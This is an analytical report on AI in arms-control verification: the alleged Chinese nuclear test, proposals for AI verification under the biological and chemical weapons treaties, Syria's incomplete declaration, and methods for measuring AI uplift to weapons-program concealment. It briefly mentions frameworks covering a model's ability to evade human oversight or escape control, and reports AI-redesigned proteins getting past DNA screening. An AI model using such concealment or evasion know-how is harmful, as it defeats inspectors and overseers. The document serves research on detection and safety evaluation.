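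The allegation concerns a hidden test, not a hidden bomb program. China and the United States both signed the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but neither has ratified it and it is not in force. China called the accusation groundless and said the United States wanted a pretext for resuming its own tests.

The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, already runs the international network that monitors for explosions. Its executive secretary, Robert Floyd, said in a CTBTO (2026) statement on 17 February that the network had detected two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart. They were too small for the organisation to determine their cause with confidence from those data alone. Its published positions for the events are about 60 kilometres apart, but positions calculated from so little data are rough.

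Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave a more confident account on the same day. He said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded "a singular explosion", and that the data did not fit an earthquake or a mining blast. He does not appear to have explained why the CTBTO had counted two events.

Independent seismologists were more cautious. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian organisation that watches for nuclear tests, told NPR (*U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026) that the ratios of the different seismic waves were consistent with an explosion. But the signal was weak and came from a single station, so he thought a natural event was still possible and could neither confirm nor rule out a test.

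Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, re-examined the recordings using waveform cross-correlation, which compares the shape of a faint signal with those of earlier events. He considered three possibilities: a test too small for the network to identify, a detectable event that the CTBTO's data centre missed, or no test at all. According to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the allegation eleven days after DiNanno's speech, although it fitted earlier speculation by outside experts. Satellite images had shown construction at the Lop Nur test site, which is consistent with test preparations but also with other work there.

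Experts can agree about a weak signal and still reach very different conclusions. Suppose, hypothetically, that an explosion is ten times as likely as an earthquake to produce a particular seismic wave pattern. A seismologist who initially put the chance of a nuclear test at 2 percent would raise it to 17 percent after seeing the pattern. An official who had seen secret intelligence and started at 50 percent would end at 91 percent. If AI analysis doubled the ratio to twenty, their estimates would be 29 and 95 percent, so the two would still disagree.

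AI might extract somewhat more from the recording, but it can't supply readings that other stations didn't make. Other kinds of evidence would help more, such as radioactive particles, the secret intelligence behind the American claim, or a visit to the site.

In September the Trump administration was holding quiet talks with China amid doubts about its compliance, according to Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026), which quotes The Wall Street Journal. On 30 September American scientists set off conventional explosives underground to improve the detection of small nuclear explosions, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026). An explosion of known size and position also gives seismologists a labelled example, the kind of data that software in this field most lacks.

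The test-ban treaty would allow inspectors to visit a suspected test site, but only once it is in force, which requires both China and the United States to ratify it.

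## Biological and chemical weapons: AI verification proposals and expert assessments

Arguments about biological weapons usually have no equivalent of the seismic recording that began the dispute over the alleged Chinese test, because the Biological Weapons Convention has no monitoring network and no inspectors. Researchers have also run very few tests of AI in this field. Most of the evidence is therefore the judgement of officials, diplomats and scientists, some of whom have a stake in the proposals they are judging.

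### Why biology offers the best cover

The convention lets its members keep dangerous microbes for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A government may legally grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine and breaks the treaty only if its purpose changes. Lucas Fluegel (2025) reports in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that some specialists increasingly think true verification may be impossible, because an observer can't immediately tell medical work from weapons work.

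Nuclear inspectors can measure the uranium entering and leaving a plant and ask about any difference. This doesn't work for microbes, because a laboratory can grow a large amount from a tiny sample. The quantities that matter can also be too small to need a distinctive building. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* adds that staff can clean up a laboratory quickly, and that many legitimate laboratories have trade secrets to protect. A laboratory's refusal to admit visitors is therefore weak evidence of weapons work.

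James Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, recalls that governments once considered restricting breweries because brewing equipment can also produce biological agents. As an example of how badly remote evidence can mislead, he cites the 1998 US bombing of a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan, which was based partly on satellite images and soil samples from nearby. Lewis treats the bombing as a mistake and remembers the suspicion as biological, although the United States alleged chemical weapons at the time.

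Current accusations are just as hard to settle. American intelligence agencies suspect that China uses research on preventing seafood poisoning as cover for work on toxin weapons, according to The Washington Times (2025). A country with a large fishing industry has good reasons to study the toxins that cause seafood poisoning, and no inspectorate can check what else its scientists do with them.

The AI company Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had blocked many attempts to use its models for research that might serve biological weapons. According to Fakti's *The New Danger*, the company also stressed that such research can serve medicine. A company that reads researchers' requests learns far more than it could from satellite images, but it still can't be sure what the research is for.

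### The American proposal

On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This surprised diplomats, because the United States had rejected the draft inspection protocol in 2001 and had resisted similar ideas since. Fluegel reports that Russia quickly called the proposal "brilliant".

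The details came almost three months later, on 15 December, when Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, spoke at a side event during the treaty's annual meeting in Geneva. Malone News' *Bioweapons Treaty Update*, on a blog that supports the initiative, reproduces his remarks. He suggested that AI could help governments fill in their yearly reports and present the results in a database. It might also flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, give early warning of an attack, help trace the attacker, and improve the screening of custom DNA orders.

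DiNanno was much more cautious about verification itself. He said that AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures" and that any system would need trusted data, secure handling and models that people could understand. He did not name a system, a source of data or an organisation to run it.

The treaty's members were already discussing verification without AI. In 2022 they set up a Working Group to strengthen the convention. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) lists compliance and verification as one of seven topics. The group failed to finish its report in December 2025. Its draft proposed a new body to develop verification measures, possibly including legally binding ones. The annual meeting lasted one day instead of the planned three because Russia blocked its agenda.

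The Working Group scheduled three more one-week sessions for 2026. No agreement on verification, with or without AI, seems to have been announced by early December 2026. Lewis wrote in August that there was little interest in formal agreements.

### What sceptics and supporters think of it

The fullest case against the proposal is *A very thin gruel, indeed*, published in The Trench by Jean Pascal Zanders, a disarmament researcher who has attended the treaty's meetings for 29 years. He notes that Trump gave the subject less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, and that no fact sheet or working paper followed. He argues that if the government had a real plan, it would have submitted a paper to the Working Group in December.

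He also argues that DiNanno's list replaced the original promise with a smaller one. Most of the items would help governments report, prepare for outbreaks or regulate their own laboratories, but would not reveal whether a state was cheating. At the Geneva event, an NGO representative asked how AI could be prepared for verification, how anyone would know it worked, and how to stop it from eroding confidence. According to Zanders, the American speakers avoided the questions.

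Zanders' criticism of the list is mostly fair. Flagging research and monitoring supply chains could raise the chance of timely detection, but only if somebody had the data and the authority to follow up a warning, and DiNanno did not explain where either would come from. However, Zanders' evidence ends in December 2025, and the vague proposal could still become more specific.

Fluegel accepts the technical objections but thinks they miss the point. He knows of nobody who believes that AI alone can close a verification gap that has lasted fifty years. But a US president who usually distrusts international bodies had praised the idea of verification, and Russia had welcomed it. Fluegel wants diplomats to act quickly by offering Washington projects it would like, such as supplying American AI tools to poorer members for medical research and treaty reports. He warned that the administration might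 otherwise lose interest.

This argument would hold even if AI were useless for finding weapons, so it is not evidence that AI can find them. It also assumes that Russia's support is sincere, but Russia blocked the annual meeting's agenda less than two weeks after he published. Still, he is right that political will matters. The 2001 protocol failed because a government rejected it, and better software would not have prevented that.

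Other supporters do make a technical case. Malone News' *The Invisible Inspectors* argues that modern biotechnology inevitably leaves traces in databases, orders, funding records and the environment, so software monitoring all of them could give early warning. It tries the method on the laboratory in Wuhan and the origins of Covid-19. This can't show whether the method works, because nobody has established how the pandemic began, and a system built to look for suspicious links will find some in any large research network.

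A more modest proposal in Georgetown Security Studies Review would have AI produce leads for human analysts and give states time to answer queries in writing. If doubts remained, members could use the treaty's existing consultations. The International Science Council's *Strengthening Compliance and Verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) similarly recommends a graded scale of compliance, a right of appeal, and remote monitoring combined with some visits. A graded scale suits this kind of evidence better than a simple finding of compliance or violation, but it would also let governments dispute a middling grade for years.

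### What AI could read about a laboratory

Analysts without access to a laboratory have to judge it from records. The table lists the main kinds of records and, for each, a pattern that might justify a question and a common innocent reason for that pattern.

| Record | What might suggest weapons work | Innocent explanation | Tests of AI so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publications | A busy laboratory suddenly publishes much less | Funding ended, or the staff moved | None known on a biological program |
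| Patents | Large budgets, but no patents or products | Basic research, or a preference for trade secrets | None known |
| Purchases | Orders out of proportion to the stated work | A new vaccine plant, or an epidemic | None known |
| Genetic sequences | Dangerous traits studied without a medical reason | Research on vaccines and treatments | Some, on recognising dangerous sequences |
| Satellite images | Military guards and unexplained production space | Defensive laboratories have guards too | Mostly nuclear and missile sites |
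| Yearly reports | A laboratory that appears in other records is missing | Careless reporting | None known |

Publications and patents are the easiest records to collect, and software can read them in any language. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether such software could have identified the Soviet program's institutes from the records of the 1980s. The test would need a model trained only on older texts, since a modern model's training data already includes information about those institutes.

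Purchases are more informative than publications because a program needs equipment whether or not it publishes. But nearly every country bought more laboratory equipment during the Covid-19 pandemic, and software designed to detect sudden increases would have flagged most of them. Analysts would have to compare each order with what the buyer later produced, and many companies don't disclose that.

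Of the items covered here, only genetic sequences have a published test close to the task of hiding or finding weapons work. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a sequence resembles a dangerous one. The Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that a study in *Science* in October 2025 found that some protein sequences redesigned by AI could get past this software in computer tests. The study didn't show that the designs were dangerous, and the screening companies had released fixes before it was published. Researchers have rarely tested AI for both concealment and detection and then improved the detection, as they did here.

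The screening test measured whether software recognises a dangerous sequence, but recognising one doesn't show why somebody wants it. A vaccine institute may have a good reason to order it. Signs of genetic engineering don't show its purpose either. In August 2026 scientists at Stanford and the Arc Institute described 16 working viruses with genomes designed by AI. The viruses infect bacteria, and the scientists hope they will lead to new treatments.

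Satellite images can show that a laboratory exists but not what its scientists are working on, as in the Soviet case. The images could help plan a visit if the host state agreed to one.

The yearly reports are the only records that governments write for the treaty itself. They are voluntary, and according to Georgetown Security Studies Review, 113 members filed one in the latest count and 74 of those restricted access to theirs. The convention has 189 members, so an outside researcher could read reports from 39 of them, or about a fifth. Other governments can see the restricted reports, so a system run by the members could cover about 60 percent of the membership, though the rest may include the ones that matter most.

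Software trained on open records would also be unfair to open countries. Suppose two countries each have 200 innocent laboratories, with public records for 180 in one and 20 in the other. If the software wrongly flags 5 percent of the laboratories it can read about, it flags nine in the open country and one in the closed one. A government that saw this might well publish less.

Supporters reply that analysts would combine the records. Whether this helps depends on how independent the records are. Suppose analysts see a 1 percent chance that a laboratory hides weapons work, and each kind of record looks suspicious three times as often for a weapons laboratory as for a defensive one. One suspicious record raises the chance to 3 percent, and six independent ones raise it to 88 percent.

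But a secret defensive laboratory, perhaps working on protecting soldiers, would also publish little, patent little and buy through the military. Its secrecy would explain several clues at once. If the six clues provided only as much evidence as two independent ones, the chance would be 8 percent. The case for AI monitoring in biology therefore depends on finding records that secrecy alone doesn't distort, and none of the proposals identifies them.

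Georgetown Security Studies Review suggests a voluntary one-year pilot, to be judged by more complete reports, clarifying exchanges between states, wide participation and users' opinions of its fairness. These are worthwhile, but the pilot could succeed on all of them without raising the chance of finding a hidden program.

### What the chemical inspectorate has done with AI

Unlike the biological treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention has compulsory declarations and an inspectorate, the OPCW. The OPCW's work on AI from 2024 included meetings with technology companies, a conference in Morocco, a research competition and a working group of 15 experts, according to the AiXist Consortium (2025), a group of non-governmental organisations. The conference stressed that AI should also help developing countries carry out the treaty (OPCW, 2025).

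The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, presents the findings of a working group that met during 2025. The most concrete of its 16 recommendations concerns declarations, which about 90 states submit in six languages and at lengths from half a page to more than 2,000 pages. Nearly a third of these states use non-standard formats, some of them handwritten, and staff have to type in all of that data. As a result, the OPCW lacks the structured records it would need to search for inconsistencies.

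The experts propose software that would turn declarations into searchable text, extract the figures and store them securely, with a person checking every record. For detection, it would be most useful for comparing states' trade declarations. When one state declares that it exported a controlled chemical, the importing state should declare a matching import. A state can use AI to write an internally consistent declaration that still contradicts those of its trading partners. Innocent mistakes also cause mismatches, so a mismatch would justify further questions but would not prove a violation.

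Following an IAEA rule, the experts also want the software to preserve each declaration exactly as the state wrote it, errors included. A language model that corrected an odd figure could remove a contradiction that an inspector needed to see.

All of this was still a proposal in March 2026. The experts suggested starting with a small pilot and advised the OPCW to hire data scientists and software engineers.

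They also suggest that AI models and automated laboratories may reduce the need for experienced chemists, in which case some signs of misuse may appear first in what people ask software to do. They recommend that the OPCW draw up a list of such signs with its member states. The companies that run the software would hold most of that evidence, and the OPCW has no right to inspect them for it.

### How incomplete Syria's declaration was

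Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people. In 2014 an international operation removed the chemicals Syria had declared, and other states destroyed them. Inspectors soon doubted that the declaration was complete. In 2016 the OPCW's director complained that many Syrian answers were "not scientifically or technically plausible", according to Al-Bab (2025). Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria's chemical weapons stockpile* (2025) reports that Bashar al-Assad's government amended its declaration 20 times without satisfying the inspectors. Inspectors also found an undeclared warfare agent in large containers at a declared site, according to Arms Control Today's *Inspectors Find New CW Agent in Syria*.

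The extent of the deception became clearer only after Assad fell in December 2024. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), reported to its council in May, compares 26 declared locations with more than 100 others that may have been involved in the programme. Inspectors had raised 26 questions about the declaration since 2014, and only seven had been resolved. In May 2026, inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several undeclared sites.

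Syria then declared another production facility, two storage sites, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents. In *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability*, Hammoud (2026) reports for Syria's state news agency that inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions destroyed under verification since 2014. Some bombs found in May were of the type used in attacks in 2017, three years after the declared stockpile left the country.

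Not everyone accepts the findings. In the Security Council, Russia questioned how quickly the OPCW seemed to be assigning blame, while France thought the discovery was only the beginning, according to UN News' *Syria*. Flatoff (2026) reports in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* that Syria's ambassador to the OPCW doubts a fully accurate declaration will be possible. In November, the OPCW's new director nevertheless praised the new government's cooperation, according to Ibrahim (2026) in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, also written for the state agency.

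AI would probably have changed little in Syria before 2024. Inspectors knew within about two years that Syria's declaration was implausible, but they needed access to the sites and documents, and the Security Council was divided. Software might have found more contradictions, faster, and might have helped Assad's officials give more plausible answers, but it would not have got inspectors into a storage site.

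AI could help much more now. The new government has handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents. By May, inspectors had visited just over 20 locations in 14 months, though the war with Iran interrupted their work. At that pace, visiting every location on the list would take years. Speed matters even with a cooperative host, because 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from one location the OPCW already knew about. Language models could search the documents for place names, shipments and staff, and help inspectors decide where to go first.

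The documents could also help test detection software, though the OPCW would have to run the test itself because much of the material is confidential. It could give the software only what inspectors had before December 2024, then check whether the software ranked the sites where munitions later turned up above the others. One country's program would be a small sample, but it would be a real case of deception with a partly known answer, which biological weapons verification lacks.

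### How the balance differs between the three kinds of weapon

| | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | IAEA, with wider access under an Additional Protocol | OPCW, with a right to challenge inspections that members have not used | None, although the UN can investigate an alleged attack |
| What outsiders can check a false account against | Measurements, samples, images and trade records | Samples and other states' declarations | Mostly open records and the state's voluntary reports |
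| Evidence on AI for detection | Tests on real footage and images, without a serious opponent | Expert proposals | Expert opinion, and tests of DNA screening |

In 2023 an advisory board to the State Department judged that AI could help the United States detect nuclear programs early, but would probably lower the barriers to making biological and chemical weapons, according to Nextgov's *AI can help predict nuclear threats, but also develop others faster* (2023). The board's judgement predates today's models, and for biological and chemical weapons it addressed how easy they are to make, not how easy they are to hide.

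AI probably helps searchers more than hiders in nuclear programs, where searchers have physical traces and some right of access, as long as they keep that access. Chemical programs fall in between. Large-scale production and trade leave records in more than one country, which helps searchers who use AI, but Syria hid bombs and rockets for more than a decade from inspectors who were already suspicious.

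AI gives the hider the clearest advantage in biological work, because most of the evidence is documents. It may still have little effect on the chance of detection. If a biological program has only a 10 percent chance of timely detection today, AI can lower that by at most 10 percentage points. A smaller staff, with fewer potential defectors, may help a hider more than better documents would.

Searchers could in principle gain more than 10 points, but probably not from software alone. If states had to declare relevant activities, AI could be used to look for evidence that contradicts their declarations, and a right to visit would let inspectors check any discrepancies. The Chemical Weapons Convention includes both requirements, but members of the Biological Weapons Convention have not agreed on either.

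## Whether AI's help to concealment can be measured

AI companies test whether their models could help someone make a weapon. They publish thresholds for how much help they consider dangerous, and promise extra precautions for models that reach them. None of the thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta covers help with hiding a state's weapons program.

### What AI developers measure

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a known kind of weapon and use it. It reaches the higher one if it lets a well-resourced team develop a new weapon, potentially as deadly as Covid-19, that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic's example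 of such a team has millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates, which is a lot for a terrorist group but little for a government.

An earlier version did cover governments. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs", according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). The version in force since July 2026 has no such threshold and mentions users backed by leading states only in its recommendations for models that can automate research.

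OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities as one of three categories. Its "High" threshold, quoted in the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, covers help that lets "novice" actors create known threats. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework* reported in August 2026 that a new version was coming, but in September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing thresholds. Nuclear weapons are not a tracked category, but they appear in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which the company published in May to show how its practices fit new laws.

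Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but only for "low to medium resourced actors". Its "stealth" level concerns a model's ability to evade human oversight of itself.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is the only one of the four that says its threat scenarios consider both state and non-state actors. It lists avoiding detection among the dangerous skills for hacking and for an AI that escapes human control, but not for chemical and biological weapons.

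| Company | Weapons covered | Who receives the help | What the help is compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical, biological | People with basic training; well-resourced teams | For new weapons, the best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI | Chemical, biological | Novices, at the High threshold | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Low to medium resourced actors | A world without generative AI |
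| Meta | Chemical, biological | Small low-skill cells up to well-resourced expert groups | Existing tools other than general-purpose AI |

The last column matters a great deal for states because a government can run a downloadable model on its own computers. AI may help it much more than having no AI would, but any one company's model may add almost nothing beyond the other models it could use. Google also considers those alternatives before a release.

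Meta's criteria may explain why developers leave concealment out. Meta includes a danger only if it can simulate how that danger would come about, and only if the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. A hidden program takes years, and other governments can stop it if they find it in time. Help with hiding a program would probably fail Meta's test, even though the resulting weapon might meet it.

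The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes all four companies, has published taxonomies of safety evaluations. These sort evaluations largely by method, from written questions to controlled trials with people, and cover what a model knows and what it helps users do. They don't seem to have a category for helping a state hide a weapons program.

Government evaluators have a similar focus. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models for chemical and biological misuse, among other dangers. The US National Nuclear Security Administration has examined Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since 2024. None of them has publicly reported testing whether models can help conceal a weapons program.

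### How an uplift trial works

AI developers' best evidence of how much their models help people with dangerous tasks comes from uplift trials. Researchers give the same task to two groups, one with an AI model and one without, and experts grade the results without knowing who had the model. The uplift is the difference between the groups' scores.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, July 2026) reports one of the largest trials so far. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The researchers, from Amazon and the company Nemesys Insights, had 527 participants plan imaginary attacks by non-state actors. One group used an unreleased model from the start, another had only ordinary internet access, and a third planned without the model and then revised its plans with it the next day. This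 let the team measure help with writing a new plan separately from help with improving an existing one.

The researchers called the uplift "material" only if a score rose by at least a tenth of its scale, the rise was statistically significant, and both conditions held for new and revised plans alike. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then changed the model's training and its content filter, and in a retest the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

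Experts judged that the model gave expert-level instruction in all four fields, in 19 to 69 percent of the cases they rated. In three of the four fields, this instruction didn't produce material uplift. A test of the model alone would have shown that it could explain something, but not whether the explanation improved what people did.

AI's measured help also depends on the kind of task. Gupta and colleagues list ten earlier studies, almost all about biology. In one from 2026, AI made 57 novices about four times as accurate at biology tasks on a computer. In another from the same year, 153 novices did practical work in a laboratory, and AI made no significant difference to the main outcome. A concealment trial that consisted only of paperwork might therefore exaggerate how much AI helps.

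### Where the design stops working

Gupta and colleagues included one measure close to concealment. For each stage of a plan, experts on terrorism and organised crime estimated how likely security forces were to stop the plot. The paper calls this "evasion likelihood", although it defines it as the chance of being caught. No one tested the estimates by trying to detect a plot, so they are only expert opinion. The hypothetical attackers were also mostly lone individuals with $7,500, whereas a state hides its program from inspectors and from foreign intelligence agencies with billions of dollars.

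The participants would also be unsuitable. Gupta and colleagues excluded people with much relevant training, because developers want to know whether a model makes a novice dangerous. A state program is an organisation that employs experts and works for years. A trial can't recruit such an organisation, and the longest session in Gupta and colleagues' trial lasted six hours.

The grading rules are a less obvious problem, because graders had to judge each stage of a plan as if all the earlier stages had succeeded. This helps identify which stages the model improves. But hidden programs often fail because two parts of the cover story contradict each other, as when North Korea's plutonium didn't match its waste. A concealment trial would have to grade the whole story together.

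Gupta and colleagues cite US government guidance that an evaluation should imitate the conditions in which people would use the model. For concealment, those conditions include someone trying to find the hidden weapons program.

### Why past cases can't settle it

The most obvious alternative to a trial, waiting to see whether searchers find fewer programs, is limited because undiscovered programs leave no data, so the record consists almost entirely of failed concealment.

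Suppose ten states run hidden programs and searchers find six. Historians will know only of those six, so the apparent success rate will be 100 percent. If AI helps the hiders, so that searchers find only four, the apparent rate will still be 100 percent. Only the number of discoveries will fall, and it would fall in the same way if fewer states had tried.

This bias can get into a threshold unintentionally. Gupta and colleagues wanted a real success rate to judge their nuclear plans against, which were about smuggling stolen material. They used 23 known thefts or illegal transfers. Authorities had recovered the material in 19 of them, which suggests a success rate of about 17 percent. But the database can't include thefts that nobody noticed, and counting ten such thefts would raise the rate to 42 percent.

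Evidence from exposed programs also arrives late. Iran's enrichment work stayed hidden for about 17 years. A program that started with AI's help in 2026 and stayed hidden as long would come to light around 2043.

One partial remedy is to study cases where a government fell or changed course and opened its files, because historians then learn about its secret work whether or not searchers had found it. South Africa's disclosure of its bombs and Syria's of its uranium metal are examples. These cases give a fairer sample, but there are very few of them and none is known to involve modern AI.

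The other remedy is capture-recapture, a statistical method biologists use to estimate how many animals a survey has missed. Suppose one agency has found four programs and another has found three, and two are on both lists. The second agency found half of the first one's programs, so its three are probably about half of the total, which makes six. The two lists together contain five, so both agencies have probably missed one. The method assumes that the agencies worked independently, but allied agencies share tips, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate too low. It also can't count programs that neither agency had any chance of finding.

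### The opponent, the baseline and publication

Researchers could produce better data in experiments, but they couldn't score concealment on its own, because its success depends on who is checking. The same false records might satisfy a hurried official but not an auditor who has the suppliers' books. A benchmark could measure whether a model writes consistent invoices, but not whether the invoices would deceive anyone.

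Chess has a similar problem and solves it with ratings, which players earn against many opponents. Researchers could rate hiding and finding teams the same way, but ratings only work well if the better side wins fairly consistently. If one hiding team did well against analysts who rely on documents and badly against those who rely on measurements, and another team did the opposite, a single number wouldn't describe either team.

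To measure how much AI lowers the chance of timely detection, researchers also need a baseline, p0, which is the chance without AI. Intelligence agencies may have an estimate, but they keep it secret. University researchers can play the searchers in an experiment, but they have no informants or secret satellites. Human sources exposed most of the past programs, so an experiment without them could greatly overstate how much a state gains from better paperwork.

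Governments could run the tests themselves in secret, as the National Nuclear Security Administration did for nuclear knowledge. That would bring in realistic searchers, but outsiders would have to trust the result.

Publishing the results could also help a hider. Gupta and colleagues avoided the obvious risk by releasing average scores but not the attack plans. In a concealment study, even an average score could encourage the opportunism that Allison and Herzog modelled. Governments would therefore have good reason to release reassuring results and withhold alarming ones. If they did, public research would suggest that AI gives hiders little help, whether or not that was true.

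### Exercises between hiding and finding teams

The most direct substitute for real cases is an exercise. One team runs an imaginary program in a simulated country and tries to keep it secret, another team searches for it, and a referee who knows the truth records whether the searchers find it before a deadline. Researchers randomly give AI to neither team, one team or both. No other method can measure how much AI helps each team and how the two effects interact.

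The difficulty is how many exercises this takes, because each one gives only a yes or a no. Suppose that searchers really succeed 60 percent of the time when the hiders have no AI and 40 percent when they do. The usual standard is a test at the 5 percent level with 80 percent power. Such a test would report a difference that doesn't exist one time in twenty, and would notice the real one four times in five. The number of exercises needed in each arm, with AI and without, is

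n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6)]² / (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 97

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent significance level, the 0.84 from the 80 percent power, and 0.5 is the average of the two success rates. The two arms together need 194 exercises. Halving the difference between the success rates roughly quadruples that number.

| What researchers want to detect | Exercises in each arm | Total |
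|---|---|---|
| A fall from 60 to 40 percent, with AI for hiders only | 97 | 194 |
| A fall from 55 to 45 percent, with AI for hiders only | 392 | 784 |
| An interaction of 20 points, with all four combinations of AI | About 190 | About 760 |

If each exercise occupied five hiders and five searchers for a week, the smallest design in the table would take 1,940 person-weeks, or about 40 years of work for one person. If the searchers were IAEA inspectors, each of the core group of 275 would have to spend three and a half weeks on it. This isn't impossible. Gupta and colleagues recruited 527 people, although they needed each for only a day or two.

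Researchers could recruit fewer teams by using each one repeatedly. But a good team tends to do well every time, so its later results add less information. If each team played five times and the correlation between its results were 0.2, researchers would need 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times as many exercises. That is about 175 exercises in each arm, played by 35 teams instead of 97. Recording a graded result, such as how long the searchers took, might also reduce the number needed in each arm from 97 to a little over 60 for an effect of the same size.

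AI agents could play both sides thousands of times, which would easily give researchers a large sample. But the results would show how models behave against each other, so researchers would still need to check them against exercises with people. The system would also be a way to practise concealment, so researchers would need to keep it as secure as the detection methods it tests.

The other weakness is that a simulated country contains only the traces its designers thought of, and running more exercises does not fix this. Real programs were discovered through a cargo ship, a defector and trucks leaving by the back of a military compound. An exercise that leaves such things out will make hiding look easier than it is. If the designers include them, they have to assume how often they happen, and the result will largely depend on that assumption.

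### Cheaper substitutes

Instrumented facilities, such as the research reactor at Oak Ridge, can supply the physical traces that a simulated country lacks. The operators know what the plant did, and researchers can keep this from the analysts. The researchers could then measure whether AI helps analysts judge the plant's activity more accurately, and whether using AI to plan that activity in advance makes the judgements less accurate. The results would cover only one part of concealment, because the tests would involve a single plant whose location everybody knows. Governments would probably classify the most informative results.

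In a replay of a past case, analysts see only the evidence available at the time and say what they would have concluded. Replays are better for measuring AI's help to detection than to concealment, because Iraq and Syria did not use AI and researchers would have to imagine how they would have used it. There are also too few cases. If analysts solved all six of the programs described earlier from the original evidence, but only three after a hiding team used AI to alter that evidence, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 18 percent of the time. To pass the usual 5 percent test, the number solved would have to fall from six to one. More analysts could replay the same six cases, but the results would still describe only those six, all of which were discovered.

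Structured forecasts are the cheapest option. Researchers ask inspectors and former intelligence officers to estimate the chance of detection with and without AI. They can also ask questions whose answers they already know, and give more weight to experts who do well on those. The opinions about concealment then at least come from people who have judged related questions well.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how AI might change the risk of epidemics. Their median estimate of the yearly risk of a man-made epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a difficult test. Most of them didn't expect that before 2030, but further testing found that a model could already do it. Weapons experts may likewise be able to estimate the effect of an AI capability but be wrong by years about when it will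 arrive. Forecasts about hidden programs also can't be checked if the programs stay hidden.

AI companies can also draw evidence from the requests people make. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked possible weapons research, which shows that this source can produce real cases. McPhillips (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reports that the case involved multiple accounts, and CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* says that the users were scientists. Uplift trials leave out skilled people like these.

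Requests to AI models show that somebody sought help, not whether the help worked. Counts of these requests are also incomplete. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports an 11-month gap in this filtering, disclosed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). No company can see what a government does with a model on the government's own computers, and a careful government would use one. Blocked accounts therefore have the same bias as the historical record, because they include only people who were caught. Companies also look mainly for requests about making weapons, and none publishes a count of requests for help with deceiving inspectors.

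### The case that uplift can be bounded

Even without a precise measurement, researchers might be able to show that AI's help to concealment is below some limit. The simplest limit is p0, which is probably low for biological programs but not for nuclear ones.

Traces that AI can't affect set a tighter limit. In the earlier invented example with ten channels, a program had a 65 percent chance of exposure, and the five physical channels alone gave 41 percent. AI that perfected every document could therefore lower the chance by at most 24 percentage points. This argument requires knowing which traces AI can't affect and how likely each is to expose a program. Inspectors know this best for measurements and samples.

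Exercises can also put an upper limit on AI's effect. With 97 in each arm, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points. If both arms had the same detection rate, researchers could be fairly confident that AI lowered detection by less than about 14 points in that exercise.

Researchers could also add an arm in which experienced specialists advise the hiders and nobody has AI. If their advice barely changes the result, a model that is no better than the specialists probably won't change it either. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison once models overtook the specialists, which may already have happened in some fields.

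### The case that it can't

Sceptics can accept all of this and still argue that each limit holds only within the exercise or example. Applying a limit to a real country requires knowing how real searchers compare with those in the exercise, and the exercise was needed because that information is secret.

The results would also go out of date quickly. Planning and running 194 exercises could reasonably take two years. At METR's older estimate of a doubling every seven months, the length of software tasks that AI can complete would grow about elevenfold in that time. The searchers' tools would change too. Gupta and colleagues also expect to have to recalibrate their scores and thresholds as models improve.

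Some of AI's help to concealment wouldn't show up in an exercise. AI could make a program faster or its staff smaller, and so easier to keep secret, but a one-week exercise with five people on each side can't reproduce that.

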